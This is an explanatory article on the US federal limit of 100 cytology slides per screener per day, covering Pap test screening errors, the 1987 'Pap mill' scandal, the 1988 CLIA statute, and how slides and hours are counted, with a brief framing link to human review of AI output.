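# Legal limits on how many items a reviewer may screen: the US cytology slide cap and its use for AI oversight

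## Pap test screening and what the slide limit restricts

The cytology slide limit in United States federal law bars anyone from examining more than 100 slides of human cells in any 24-hour period. Cytology is the study of cells under a microscope, and its best-known use is the Pap test, which screens women for cervical cancer. The limit is part of a reform of laboratory law that followed a 1987 scandal over laboratories that rushed their Pap tests. It is one legal answer to the question of how many items a reviewer can judge in a day before the quality of their judgment drops, which also arises for people who check the output of AI systems.

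### The test and the screener's task

The Pap test is named after George Papanicolaou, who first proposed it in 1928. A clinician scrapes cells from the cervix, the lower end of the uterus, with a brush or spatula. In the original version, the conventional smear, the clinician spreads the cells directly onto a glass slide. In the liquid-based version, the cells go into a vial of preservative, and laboratory equipment later spreads a thin film of them on a slide. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) quotes a cytology director at the Mayo Clinic as saying that well over 90 percent of US Pap tests were liquid-based. With either method, laboratory staff then stain the slide, which makes abnormal cells easier to tell from normal ones, according to Yale Medicine's patient guide *Pap Smear*.

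Pap test screening is mainly meant to find precancerous changes while a small operation can still remove them. Most cervical cancers begin with an infection by human papillomavirus (HPV), a common sexually transmitted virus. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* (Macios and Nowakowski, 2022) puts the interval between infection and invasive cancer at 10 to 12 years or more in the great majority of cases, which leaves time for several tests.

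Regular testing has had a large effect on cervical cancer. In Sweden, incidence fell from 20 cases per 100,000 women in 1965 to 6.6 in 2005, according to Bengtsson and Malm's *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears* (2014). The US death rate from the disease fell by 70 percent between the 1940s and the 1990s, according to *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997), a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC expected most of the remaining deaths to occur among women who had never had a Pap test or had gone five years without one, so laboratory errors could account for only a minority of those deaths.

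Cervical cancer screening now uses a molecular test for HPV as well as the Pap test. The Women's Preventive Services Initiative recommends a Pap test every three years for women aged 21 to 29 (*Screening for Cervical Cancer*). *New federal screening guidance expands cervical cancer testing* (Malhotra, 2026) reports that federal guidance now advises an HPV test every five years for average-risk women aged 30 to 65.

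The first person to examine a Pap slide is usually a cytotechnologist, a laboratory professional who has typically had about a year of specialized training in reading cells. This first human examination is called primary screening. The cytotechnologist searches the slide with a 10x lens and switches to a 40x lens when something looks suspicious. In a cell that is turning malignant, the nucleus grows larger and more irregular, the cytoplasm around it shrinks, and the chromatin (the material in the nucleus that carries the DNA) becomes coarse and uneven.

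These signs are easy enough to describe but difficult to find among so many cells. A conventional smear holds a few hundred thousand, and Bengtsson and Malm estimate that a screener must look at around 1,000 fields of view to cover it at low magnification. A liquid-based slide holds fewer, from 5,000 to 100,000 according to *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review of an AI-assisted slide reader.

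Very few of those cells may be abnormal. Macios and Nowakowski cite a study in which half of the slides that screeners had wrongly passed as normal had fewer than 100 abnormal cells. On a smear of 200,000 cells, that is less than one cell in 2,000. In a similar analysis, 79 percent of the missed slides had fewer than 100 abnormal cells, compared with 11 percent of the slides screeners had correctly flagged.

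The Code of Federal Regulations' *Laboratory Requirements*, the federal rules for medical laboratories, require a technical supervisor (the pathologist in charge of the cytology laboratory) to confirm every Pap slide that the screener considers abnormal, as well as slides with only reactive or reparative changes. The laboratory must re-examine at least 10 percent of the cases that a cytotechnologist considers normal before it reports the results. It can therefore report as many as nine in ten normal results after only one person has examined the slides.

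This arrangement saves work, because most slides are normal and a second full reading of each would nearly double the workload. A pathologist sees the screener's false alarms and can correct them, but most of the abnormal slides the screener misses go straight to the patient's doctor as normal results.

### Missed cases and how they arise

A miss of this kind is a false negative, an abnormal case that the laboratory reports as normal. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that the reviewer flags, and the false-negative rate is the share that the reviewer misses. If a cytotechnologist reads 100 slides, of which 5 are abnormal, and flags 4 of those 5, the sensitivity is 80 percent and the false-negative rate is 20 percent.

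If the screener raised no false alarms, 99 of the 100 verdicts were correct. Someone who called every slide normal without looking would have been correct on 95. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of screening, and sensitivity is a better one. The 10 percent review is also unlikely to catch the error in the example. If a supervisor rereads 10 randomly chosen slides from the 96 that the screener called normal, the chance that the missed slide is among them is about one in ten.

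A false-negative rate of 20 percent is plausible. The CDC used it in an example in which screening 1,000 slides found 20 positive cases at first and 5 more on rescreening, and suggested that a laboratory with a higher rate might have a problem. The agency estimated that the lowest rate manual screening could achieve was about 5 percent, which means that even a very good laboratory would miss about one abnormal slide in 20.

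Some false negatives are sampling errors, for which the cytotechnologist is not responsible. The abnormal cells never reach the slide because the brush missed the lesion, the lesion was out of reach, or the cells did not transfer to the glass. Careful laboratory work cannot recover these cells, and the cytotechnologist cannot tell such a slide from a healthy woman's. Other false negatives are screening errors, in which the abnormal cells are on the slide but the cytotechnologist overlooks or misjudges them.

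A limit on slides per day can affect only screening errors, and probably not all of those. The causes of error that the CDC lists include a scarcity of abnormal cells, blood or inflammation that hides them, poor laboratory technique and inattention. The agency says the workload limit is a way to avoid mistakes from fatigue or haste. A badly trained screener would still misjudge cells when rested and unhurried.

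Researchers have estimated how many false negatives are screening errors by rereading old slides that laboratories had reported as normal, and their results vary widely. In a pooled analysis of 655 such slides described by Macios and Nowakowski, reviewers reclassified 340 (52 percent) as abnormal, and in three other studies the figure was 53 to 61 percent. Other groups found misreading in only 4.6 to 15 percent. One study attributed 81 percent of the negative results that preceded a cancer diagnosis to sampling.

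Some of this variation may come from the rereading. The CDC cautioned that an exhaustive search of a slide does not reproduce routine screening, and such a search will find cells that few people would notice on an ordinary working day. Taken at face value, the studies imply that screening errors account for anywhere from 5% to 60% of false negatives. That range is too wide to predict how many missed cases a workload limit could prevent.

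Published figures for the sensitivity of the Pap test compare the result of the whole test with the disease in the patient. Sampling errors lower these figures as well as reading errors, so they cannot be used to grade cytotechnologists. Macios and Nowakowski, for example, cite a meta-analysis in which cytology detected 72.2 percent of moderate or worse precancerous lesions in women aged 30 and over, while HPV tests detected 93.9 percent.

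Repeated testing catches some of the lesions that a single test misses. The CDC calculated that with a false-negative rate of 25 percent, the chance that three yearly tests all miss the same lesion is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 1.6 percent. This assumes that the three errors are independent, which is optimistic, because every test may miss a lesion deep in the cervical canal, where the brush does not reach. Catching a missed lesion also takes longer now than it did under yearly testing, because at three-year intervals the third test comes six years after the first.

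### The limit and the agencies that apply it

One person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and may not examine that many in less than an eight-hour workday. The maximum rate is therefore 12.5 slides an hour, or 4.8 minutes per slide. This is an average over the time spent screening, so a cytotechnologist may spend three minutes on an easy slide and seven on a hard one. The maximum falls in proportion for someone who screens for only part of the day, to 50 slides in four hours. Slides that a cytotechnologist reads at a second laboratory count toward the same 100, and so do slides of cells from other parts of the body.

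A screener who reads the US maximum of 100 slides in eight hours has 4.8 minutes for each, while Bengtsson and Malm put the average for a conventional smear at 5 to 10 minutes. They cite a recommendation that no one should screen for more than seven hours or read more than 70 samples a day, which works out at six minutes a slide. At that pace, they calculate, the screener has to inspect about three fields of view every second. At the US maximum, a screener reading conventional smears would have to inspect about 3.5 fields a second for eight hours. Liquid-based slides are less demanding because they hold fewer cells in a smaller area. Still, the legal maximum is faster than the pace Bengtsson and Malm consider normal, and it is hard to defend as anything but an outer limit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, 100 slides is "an absolute maximum number" and laboratories must not use it as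 an individual's performance target.

The slide limit's legal basis is the U.S. Congress's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (CLIA), which governs the country's medical laboratories. Three agencies administer it, and the FDA's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA)* describes their duties. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), called the Health Care Financing Administration until 2001, certifies and inspects laboratories and enforces the rules. The CDC develops technical standards and guidelines, including for cytology.

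The FDA's formal task under CLIA is to sort laboratory tests by complexity. It also influences the slide count because it authorizes the machines that select cells for the screener to look at, and laboratories must follow the instructions that come with them. For the AI-assisted reader mentioned above, the FDA interpreted the limit of 100 as 100 full manual reviews and counted each machine-assisted case as half a slide.

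### Caps, quotas, minimum volumes and staffing ratios

The slide limit is a throughput cap, a legal maximum on the number of items one person may review in a set period. Several other kinds of numerical work rules have quite different effects.

Before 1988, some cytotechnologists had to meet production quotas of more than 200 slides a day, all read by hand, according to the cytopathologist Ann Moriarty, whom Paxton interviewed. Over eight hours, that leaves less than two and a half minutes a slide. A cap limits the pace of work, but it becomes a quota if a laboratory expects every screener to read the full 100 slides a day. Although the federal rule prohibits this, Moriarty still saw some danger that US laboratories would treat the limit as "something to shoot for".

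A minimum volume guards against the opposite problem, a reviewer who sees too few cases to stay in practice. For mammography, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards* require a physician to interpret at least 960 examinations over 24 months, an average of 40 a month. A physician who falls short must read further examinations under supervision before working independently again. A minimum and a cap could apply to the same person without conflict, because a cytotechnologist working at the legal maximum would reach 960 slides in ten working days.

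A staffing ratio ties the number of workers to the amount of work an institution takes on, for example by requiring a laboratory to employ one cytotechnologist for every 100 slides it receives in a day. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) set no such ratio for cytology and required only "a sufficient number" of cytotechnologists. The cap does impose a minimum number of staff, since a laboratory that wants 1,000 slides read by hand in a day needs at least ten people to read them. But a ratio would not protect the individual slide as a cap does. A laboratory with two cytotechnologists and 200 slides would meet the one-to-100 ratio even if one of them read 160 slides and the other 40.

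## How missed cancers led Congress to limit slides

Until 1990, federal regulations let each laboratory, or the pathologist who supervised it, decide how many slides a screener could read in a day. Many laboratories paid screeners by the slide, which gave them a reason to hurry, and most misses went unnoticed because nobody looked at the slide again. Congress ordered a limit in 1988, after two years of press reports and hearings about these practices. A government agency later set the limit at 100 slides a day, after first settling on 120.

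### Piecework and second jobs

Some laboratories sold the Pap test at a loss to attract other business. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*, they charged doctors as little as $1 a smear in return for orders for more expensive tests, such as urinalyses. A trained person had to read every slide by hand, so a laboratory that charged so little needed its screeners to read a great many slides.

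Figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*, a 1988 article on California laboratories, show how strong the incentive could be. Part-time cytotechnologists at Cancer Screening Services, a company in North Hollywood, earned at least 80 cents a slide after a recent strike won them a raise. Full-time cytotechnologists in the state started at roughly $14,000 to $26,000 a year, or $56 to $104 a day over 250 working days. Someone on the lowest salary who read 75 extra slides at 80 cents each would have more than doubled the day's pay.

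Many cytotechnologists earned the extra money at a second laboratory. Donald York, president of the California Association of Cytotechnologists, told the newspaper that about 150 people in the Los Angeles area held two such jobs and averaged 150 to 250 slides a day. This was his own estimate, and his members had an interest in better pay and lighter workloads. If he was roughly right, some of them must have been reading very fast, because at 4.8 minutes a slide, the average pace at today's federal maximum, 150 slides take 12 hours and 250 take 20.

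York said it was "hard to say no" to the money, and that screeners in that position could convince themselves they were doing a good job. This is plausible, because screeners seldom learned what they had missed. A screener who overlooked a few abnormal cells might not find out until the patient developed cancer years later, if at all.

Laboratories also had too few people to read their slides, which added to the pressure. About one in five cytotechnologist positions in California were vacant, and the state's three remaining training programs had nine students in total. Working cytotechnologists could take on as much extra paid work as they could manage.

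R. Marshall Austin, a pathologist who later led the American Society of Cytopathology, blamed the management of the larger laboratories. In CAP Today's *Past now present with cytology PT* (2005), he said that some of these laboratories had pushed cytotechnologists, who were generally qualified, to read too many slides. If he is right, testing cytotechnologists' competence would not have solved the problem, because a skilled one could pass an unhurried examination and still miss cancers while reading 200 slides a day.

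### The 1987 articles

Wall Street Journal reporter Walt Bogdanich brought laboratory errors to national attention in 1987. His first article, in February, opened with the death from cancer of Janice Johnson, a 34-year-old mother of two. He went on to describe other patients harmed by laboratory mistakes and criticized the lack of government regulation. This account comes from *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs* (Mahkorn, 1995), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Mahkorn, a physician who wanted Congress to exempt doctors' offices from the 1988 law, considered the press coverage naive and sometimes sensational.

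The Journal covered the subject again on its front page on November 2, this time focusing mainly on the Pap test. The headline, which Paxton quotes, described "cut-rate Pap mills" whose screeners had an "incentive to rush". The Journal ran another story on December 29 and Newsweek ran one the following January, according to *The Papanicolaou Test for Cervical Cancer Detection* (1989), an article in the Journal of the American Medical Association. IRE, an association of investigative journalists, lists a series about slipshod laboratories and misread Pap tests that WGN-TV in Chicago broadcast from November 9 to 11.

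The most damaging number was the error rate for Pap tests. *Quality Assurance and Disciplinary Action for Independent Clinical Laboratories* (1989), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the federal health department (HHS), repeats a Journal claim that the tests missed cancer or abnormal cells 20 to 40 percent of the time. IRE summarizes the Journal's finding as about one in four cancers going undetected. John Whitelaw, who represented the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists before the California legislature, gave a lower range of 5 to 20 percent and added that the rate depended on who took the sample as well as who read the slide.

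Whitelaw's qualification also applies to the Journal's figure. The figure was good evidence that the Pap test often failed, but because it included sampling errors, it could not be used to work out how many failures were caused by haste.

The evidence that screeners were rushed came from accounts of how laboratories worked. In December 1987 a Washington-area television documentary reported that laboratories used untrained staff, that patients had died after incorrect results, and that cytotechnologists often had to review two to three times the recommended number of cases a day. A Senate report gave the same figure in 1988.

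### Why California's 75-slide law failed

California already barred laboratories from asking a cytotechnologist to read more than 75 slides a day, but the cytotechnologist could volunteer to read more. The Los Angeles Times explained that many laboratories got around the law by paying per slide and letting people choose how many to read. The law also didn't limit a person's total across jobs, so someone could read 75 slides at each of two laboratories and reach 150, the bottom of York's range, without volunteering to exceed the limit at either.

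Screeners and laboratories both gained from the extra slides, while the patients who could be harmed had no say. But the law treated overwork as something an employer imposes, on the assumption that a screener who was free to refuse would do so. To protect patients, a limit had to apply even when the screener agreed to the work.

Enforcement was also weak. State inspectors visited 920 laboratories every two years and another 1,080 every one to five years. They did not inspect laboratories in doctors' offices, because most were exempt from state licensing.

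Loretta Embree was tested regularly, and for four years three laboratories in Southern California reported her Pap tests as normal. A fourth laboratory then found an abnormality, and she needed surgery to freeze and destroy the affected tissue. Embree said a pathologist re-examined her old slides and told her that three of those originally called normal should have been called abnormal. She filed a complaint with the state health department, which was still reviewing it when the newspaper told her story. The account doesn't include how fast anyone read her slides, so it is evidence that slides were misread but not of the cause.

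In 1988 California legislators introduced five Assembly bills on the quality of Pap tests. Sally Tanner and Jackie Speier combined them into one, which would have limited each cytotechnologist to 80 gynecological slides a day and 19,000 a year. The annual limit equals about 237 days at the daily maximum. The bill barely passed the Assembly Health Committee. A state Senate committee gave in to industry pressure and removed the daily limit from a similar bill by Milton Marks.

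The laboratories mainly argued that any such number was arbitrary. Michael Arnold, spokesman for the California Clinical Labs Association, said the limits ignored differences in individual ability. Cytotechnologists do differ, and a limit of 80 slides may well be too low for some and too high for others. But a laboratory can only find out who reads quickly and accurately by checking many of each person's slides, and the laboratories that caused the scandal had little reason to do that.

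Virginia Cardin, the president of Cancer Screening Services, thought a flat limit would in effect become a quota. It would hurt slow, careful screeners, she argued, because employers would prefer to hire someone who could reliably read the full 80 slides. But she called 80 to 100 slides a day a reasonable legal maximum, and said it was the usual load for her own full-time staff.

The California Medical Association opposed the Marks bill and was still reviewing the Assembly's version. Its spokesman, Bill Cleveland, said supporters had not shown "major evidence" of a screening problem in California, and that no law could abolish false results. Cardin's figures are hard to reconcile with his claim about the evidence. Supervisors at her company reread 10 percent of the slides that cytotechnologists had called normal, and found that 5 to 6 percent of the reread slides had been misread.

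That rate is surprisingly high. *Consumer Federation of America and Public Citizen v. US Department of Health* (Wald 1996), a federal appeals court opinion on the later rules, puts the average share of abnormal slides in a working day at 5 percent. If Cardin's figure referred only to serious errors, her laboratory would have been missing about as many abnormal slides as it found, so the figure probably included minor disagreements. It also complicates the case for the bill, because Cardin's full-time staff were already working at about the proposed limit and supervisors were still finding errors.

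The shortage of cytotechnologists was a more practical difficulty. Cancer Screening Services had processed 855,000 Pap tests in the previous year. It would have needed 45 full-time cytotechnologists reading 19,000 slides a year each, five times the number of students then training in the state. California still adopted a limit of 80 slides. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector whom Paxton interviewed in 2010, said the limit applied to laboratories in California and to those elsewhere that read slides from the state.

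### The hearings and the 1988 statute

Both houses of Congress held hearings on medical laboratories in 1988. They covered tests for cholesterol, drugs and AIDS antibodies as well as the Pap test. The HHS Inspector General testified and released a draft of the laboratory oversight report mentioned above. His staff had found that most states had no special rules for Pap tests and that the federal standards were inadequate. From 1985 through 1987, Medicare removed only 78 laboratories from the program, 25 of them just for particular kinds of test. The federal government regulated about 4,500 independent laboratories at the time.

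The Senate committee heard evidence that many laboratories employed poorly trained screeners and made them work at two to three times the recommended maximum. According to Wald's summary, Congress concluded that some laboratories screened so rapidly that the risk of a wrong diagnosis was extremely high. This finding rested on testimony, and nobody seems to have surveyed laboratories to see how common such speeds were. The Washington documentary had used the same multiple a few months earlier, so the two sources may not be independent. The multiple does fit what York said about Los Angeles. If 150 to 250 slides a day was two to three times the recommended maximum, that maximum was around 80.

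Critics thought Congress had acted on too little evidence. Pamela Nash of the American Association of Clinical Chemists called the result "legislation by anecdote", according to Mahkorn. Mahkorn adds that one Senate witness, a woman with cervical cancer, had brought a malpractice suit in which an expert reviewer found no laboratory error. Mahkorn also cites the argument that regulators could already have closed any of the Pap mills under a 1967 law.

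Federal officials could act against a laboratory that broke the rules, but the rules set no maximum number of slides, so a laboratory whose supervisor approved 200 a day violated no federal workload limit. To close it, officials would have needed evidence of some other violation, and inspectors were short of time to find one. Budget cuts had reduced the share of laboratories that states had to inspect each year to 68 percent.

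Three professional societies of pathologists and cytologists opposed the law. According to *A Woman's Worry*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, they argued that none of the Pap mills was accredited by the American Society of Cytology or the College of American Pathologists. They would have preferred a rule that made such laboratories seek accreditation. The article also warned about cost. In New York, where similar state rules had applied since 1988, the average price of a Pap test had risen from $10 to $30. Some of that increase was worthwhile, because prices too low to pay for careful reading were part of the original problem. But higher prices could also keep poorer women from being tested.

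The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments became law on October 31, 1988. According to CMS's *Questions and Answers*, problems in cytology testing prompted the whole statute, although it covers every kind of medical laboratory. Its section on cytology, 42 U.S.C. 263a(f)(4), requires the Secretary of HHS to set standards on eight matters.

Two of them concern workload. The Secretary must set the maximum number of slides that any individual may screen in 24 hours, and must require laboratories to record how many slides each person screens and how many hours that person spends on them. The words "any individual" closed both gaps in the California law. The maximum applies to a person's total across all laboratories, and a screener cannot volunteer to exceed it.

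Two more provisions are meant to find errors and the people who make them. The Secretary must set criteria for rescreening, such as a random sample of normal slides, extra checks on women at high risk, and a review of a patient's earlier slides when a new one is abnormal. The Secretary must also have individual screeners' proficiency evaluated periodically, with announced and unannounced tests at their workplace. Committee members in both houses cared a good deal about these tests. The Federal Register (2009) quotes the Senate report's warning that the lack of a federal testing requirement and other standards for cytology "may endanger the health of American women".

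The remaining four deal with the slides and the laboratory. Laboratories must detect badly prepared slides, give no diagnosis from them and notify the doctor. They must keep slides for as long as the Secretary requires. All screening must take place on the premises of a certified laboratory, so screeners cannot take slides home. People able to judge the quality of cytology work must inspect that work periodically.

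### From 120 slides to 100

Congress required a maximum but left the number to HHS. In August 1988, before the statute passed, the department's Health Care Financing Administration (now CMS) had already proposed tougher rules for the 12,000 laboratories then under federal regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Proposes Tougher Rules for Clinical Labs* reported that the proposed rules included more rescreening of normal Pap tests. The agency also invited comments on different ways to limit workload.

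It published its answer in the Federal Register (1990) on March 14, with a summary of the comments. Most commenters on workload wanted a daily maximum, most often between 80 and 100 slides. Most pathologists, however, wanted no federal limit and preferred to leave the decision to each laboratory's supervisor. Cytotechnologists replied that supervisors already had this power, and that as a result people were reading too many slides and reporting diseased samples as normal.

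The agency sided with the cytotechnologists, but it set a higher limit than most commenters had suggested. One person could examine up to 120 slides in 24 hours, and at most two-thirds of them, or 80, could be slides that nobody had read before. The other 40 had to be for quality control, rescreening or proficiency tests. Nobody could examine all 120 in less than six hours.

Supervisors also had to set a limit for each person based on performance and reconsider it every month. This addressed Arnold's complaint about individual ability, although no one's limit could exceed 120 slides.

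The agency said it chose 80 because commenters had suggested that figure most often. It gave no reason for the extra 40, and it cited no study of how accuracy changes with workload. It did discuss research elsewhere in the same document, where it mentioned several studies on whether better-qualified staff produce better test results and judged them too limited to settle the question.

The limit changed again within two years. In May 1990, HHS published a broader proposal to carry out the statute. It received about 60,000 comments, according to *Consumer Federation of America v. Dept. of Health* (Kessler, 1995), the trial court's opinion in the case that Wald later heard on appeal. Much of the argument was about matters other than the slide limit. About 14,470 comments dealt with a plan to sort laboratory tests into categories, and more than 95 percent of these opposed the plan.

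The final rule of February 28, 1992, which took effect that September, set the present maximum of 100 slides in no less than eight hours. It lowered the 1990 rule's total from 120 slides to 100 and its fastest average pace from 20 slides an hour to 12.5. But it also let a cytotechnologist read 100 new slides a day, up from 80, which raised the daily limit by a quarter for laboratories that mostly needed new slides read.

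According to the Federal Register (2000), the 1992 limit was meant to ensure that each person has enough time to examine the slides. That explains why there is a limit, but not why it is 100 rather than 80 or 120. The choice of 100 looks like a compromise, since it is halfway between the two figures in the 1990 rule and was the top of the range that commenters had favored.

The cytopathologist Ann Moriarty told Paxton that the original numbers "were just decided upon without any scientific backing". The 1990 document supports her claim, since the agency relied on what commenters preferred. The statute also required five studies on the law's relevance and effects, including one on how often inaccurate results harmed patients. Mahkorn reports that HHS had not started any of them when it published the final rule in 1992, and that officials said they had no money for the studies.

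Still, Cardin, York's figures and most of the commenters all support a normal full-time load of around 80 to 100 slides. These people knew the work, and they agreed on the load even though several of them disagreed about whether the law should set a limit at all. That is reasonable evidence of how many slides a competent screener could get through in a day. It is much weaker evidence of how many cancers that screener would miss at 80 slides compared with 100, because without rescreening they had little way of knowing.

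Moriarty suggested a better method, which is to decide what sensitivity the test should have and then find the workload at which screeners achieve it. If the goal were 95 percent and screeners reached it only at 40 slides a day, the limit should be 40. To do this, regulators in 1992 would have needed measurements at several workloads. They would also have had to decide how many missed cases to accept when there were too few cytotechnologists to read every slide slowly.

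A limit could do some good by stopping laboratories from demanding 200 slides a day, even if no one knew whether 80 or 100 was the better maximum. Moriarty herself considered workload limits one of the main reasons cytology had improved since 1988. Austin had criticized the law in Reason magazine for its cost and red tape, yet he told CAP Today in 2005 that the slide limits were probably its most significant improvement to cytology. These are professional opinions, not measured effects, but Austin's carries some extra weight because he disliked so much else in the law.

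Regulators could reasonably choose a lower number, as New York's proposal shows. Proposed revisions to the state's laboratory standards, which the Wadsworth Center (2026) issued in August, would set a maximum of 80 gynecologic slides in no less than eight hours, or 100 when the work includes other kinds of cytology. For Pap tests, that would give the screener an average of six minutes a slide instead of 4.8.

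## How slides, hours and individual limits are counted

A daily limit of 80 or 100 slides means little without rules on what counts as a slide, which of a person's jobs count and how long the reading must take. Those rules are in paragraph (d) of section 493.1274, the cytology section of the federal laboratory regulations, whose current text appears in the government's online edition, eCFR's *Part 493—Laboratory Requirements* (2026). Most of the paragraph's clauses block a way of rushing the screener while staying within the daily maximum.

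The laboratory must write and follow policies that enforce the limits. If a cytotechnologist voluntarily screens more slides than the limit allows, the laboratory is therefore in breach. This was not the case under the California law of the 1980s.

### The maximum of 100

An individual may examine no more than 100 slides in each 24-hour period, "irrespective of the site or laboratory", so working a second job or a double shift does not raise the limit.

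Each slide carrying one patient's specimen counts as one toward the limit of 100. A laboratory cannot halve its count by putting two patients' cells on the same slide, and a patient whose sample fills three slides adds three to the count. Pap slides and slides of other cells count toward the same limit, so a screener who has read 100 Pap slides cannot go on to read thyroid slides.

The regulation does not specify when a 24-hour period begins. The natural reading of "each 24-hour period" is any 24 consecutive hours. A laboratory that totals its records by date would not notice if a cytotechnologist exceeded the limit by reading 100 slides between 4 p.m. and midnight and another 100 by 8 a.m., because neither date's total would exceed 100.

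The same clause forbids laboratories to use the maximum as an individual's performance target. This addresses a concern Virginia Cardin raised during California's debate over its own limit, that a flat number would become a quota. UnityPoint Health Methodist, which runs a hospital laboratory, includes the ban in its written policy. The policy describes the limits as maximums, not goals, and rules out a daily quota of 100 slides.

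Taken literally, however, the ban on using the legal maximum as a target covers only the figure of 100, so a laboratory could expect 95 slides a day from everyone without violating it. The ban is also hard to enforce, because the regulation requires records of slides and hours, and a manager can set a target without writing it down.

### Hours and prorating

A screener must take at least an eight-hour workday to examine 100 slides. Without that floor, a laboratory could have someone read all 100 in a morning and still comply with the daily maximum. For anyone who examines slides for less than eight hours, the laboratory has to prorate:

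maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8

In a four-hour shift, the maximum is 4 × 100 ÷ 8, or 50 slides. In a three-hour shift, it is 37.5, so a screener who reads 38 whole slides has exceeded the limit.

Prorating applies to part-time staff and to full-time employees who have other duties. If a cytotechnologist works eight hours but spends three of them staining slides and entering data, she may read at most 62 slides in the remaining five hours under the formula. If the limit depended only on the length of her workday, she could read 100 slides in those five hours, at three minutes each.

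Few people can therefore legally read 100 slides by hand in a day. The cytopathologist Ann Moriarty told Paxton that even cytotechnologists on a full workday might screen for only 6.5 or seven hours, which would limit them to 81 or 87 slides. The hourly pace of 12.5 slides limits most of the workforce, while the daily total mainly restricts people with long days or second jobs.

The formula also has no lower bound. Robert Bredt, the laboratory inspector, gave the extreme case of a laboratory that reads a single slide in a year. If the reader takes four minutes over it, the laboratory has exceeded the limit, because a rate of 12.5 slides an hour allows only 0.83 of a slide in that time. A slide read on its own must take at least 4.8 minutes.

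This looks absurd for a single slide, since nobody gets tired from reading one, and a four-minute slide is lawful in a longer session where others take more time. But the same arithmetic also applies to a more worrying case. A pathologist who reads ten slides in a spare half hour spends three minutes on each, and the limit for 30 minutes is six slides. Bredt said that several laboratories had told him they couldn't possibly have a problem because they never reached 100 slides in a day, or even in a month. They had overlooked that the limit is lower for shorter sessions.

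The CDC gave fatigue and haste as its reasons for limiting workload. The 100-slide total addresses fatigue, and prorating, which treats every hour alike, addresses haste. If accuracy falls as the day goes on, someone who screens for only two hours could perhaps exceed 12.5 slides an hour without missing more, and screeners should work more slowly in the eighth hour than in the first. Moriarty doubted that anyone had really studied the prorating method and said that nobody had rigorously determined the formula.

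### Slides that count as half

A laboratory may count a slide as half a slide if the specimen comes from somewhere other than the cervix, the laboratory prepared it with a liquid-based method, and the cells cover no more than half of the available slide. A thin preparation of fluid from around the lungs is a typical example. Bredt described such fluids as relatively easy to screen, particularly when they contain few cells.

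A cytotechnologist could therefore read 60 Pap slides and 80 of these smaller preparations in eight hours, because 60 + (80 × 0.5) = 100. Someone who read nothing but half-weight slides could examine 200, at an average of 2.4 minutes each. The prorating formula still applies, so in four hours the maximum would be 100 such slides. (Pap slides that a computer has screened first can also count as half, under separate instructions for each machine.)

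A Pap slide read entirely by hand counts as a whole slide even if a liquid-based method has concentrated its cells in a small area. The risk of an uncorrected error might explain why non-gynecologic slides are counted differently, since the area to be searched can't. A technical supervisor has to review every non-gynecologic slide, whatever the cytotechnologist concluded. Most Pap slides that the cytotechnologist calls normal are not reviewed again, so reading them too quickly does more harm.

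Apart from this allowance, the same limit covers Pap slides and other slides. Moriarty objected to this. She said that cytotechnologists in large laboratories who read many thyroid samples and fine-needle biopsies commonly work at higher rates because reading them is "a whole different process", yet the law had "dumped everything in one bucket". She was more concerned about people in Pap laboratories who consistently reached 100 slides.

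Her complaint has merit because a supervisor rereads all of the non-gynecologic slides. A separate, higher limit for them would probably cause little additional disease to be missed, but it would be hard to define. An inspector can see whether cells cover half a slide, but rating the difficulty of each type of specimen would require evidence on reading times and errors, and laboratories would have an incentive to classify as much work as possible as easy.

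In a comment for the cytotechnologists' professional society, Roberson (2012) asked for a looser rule, arguing that the 100-slide limit predates automated screening and much of the technology now in use, and that the regulation should be flexible enough to accommodate new methods. Federal agencies invited comments on the CLIA regulations again in July 2026. The American Hospital Association's *CMS releases RFI on clinical laboratory regulations* lists "specialty testing areas" among the topics, a category broad enough to include cytology.

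### Pathologists and second jobs

The limit covers anyone who is the first to examine a slide, including a pathologist. Otherwise a laboratory short of cytotechnologists could give the excess slides to its pathologists and have them read at any speed. Moriarty said some pathologists did not realize they had to keep a workload record when they did the primary screening.

A pathologist who does primary screening as a technical supervisor does not have to count tissue slides, such as biopsies, or cytology slides that someone else has already examined. Confirming a cytotechnologist's abnormal findings is a large part of the supervisor's job and would otherwise use up the daily limit. But the exemption also means that a pathologist could read 100 new slides and a stack of biopsies on the same day, even though the uncounted biopsies are just as tiring to read.

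Bredt gave Paxton a stricter account, saying that pathologists must also report their workload when they re-examine normal slides for quality control or review a patient's normal slides from the previous five years after a serious finding. This is hard to reconcile with the exemption, unless he meant that pathologists must record this work without counting it toward the 100-slide limit.

Cytotechnologists have no such exemption. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires them to document every slide they examine or review, so when an experienced cytotechnologist rechecks a colleague's normal slides, those slides count toward her own limit. She must also record the slides she reads for any other laboratory or employer and the hours she spends examining slides. The laboratory must keep a record of each person's slides and hours at all sites.

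The count is least reliable when a cytotechnologist has a second job. A laboratory can count the slides read on its own premises, but it normally learns about slides read elsewhere from the cytotechnologist, who may be earning extra money by reading them. Section 493.1274 does not create a shared register where two employers could compare totals. An inspector checking one laboratory's records would have the same difficulty.

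### The limit for each person

The legal maximum is the same for everyone, but people differ in how fast they can work without making mistakes. The regulation therefore requires the technical supervisor to set a separate maximum for each person who does primary screening. The supervisor must reassess each limit at least every six months and adjust it when necessary, and the laboratory must keep a record of it.

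The supervisor must base the limit on two kinds of evidence. One is the review of 10 percent of the cases the cytotechnologist called normal, which can reveal missed abnormalities. The other is a comparison of the cytotechnologist's readings with the supervisor's own on slides the supervisor already has to check, which are the Pap slides the cytotechnologist flagged and all non-gynecologic slides. This comparison shows whether the cytotechnologist grades abnormal cells correctly.

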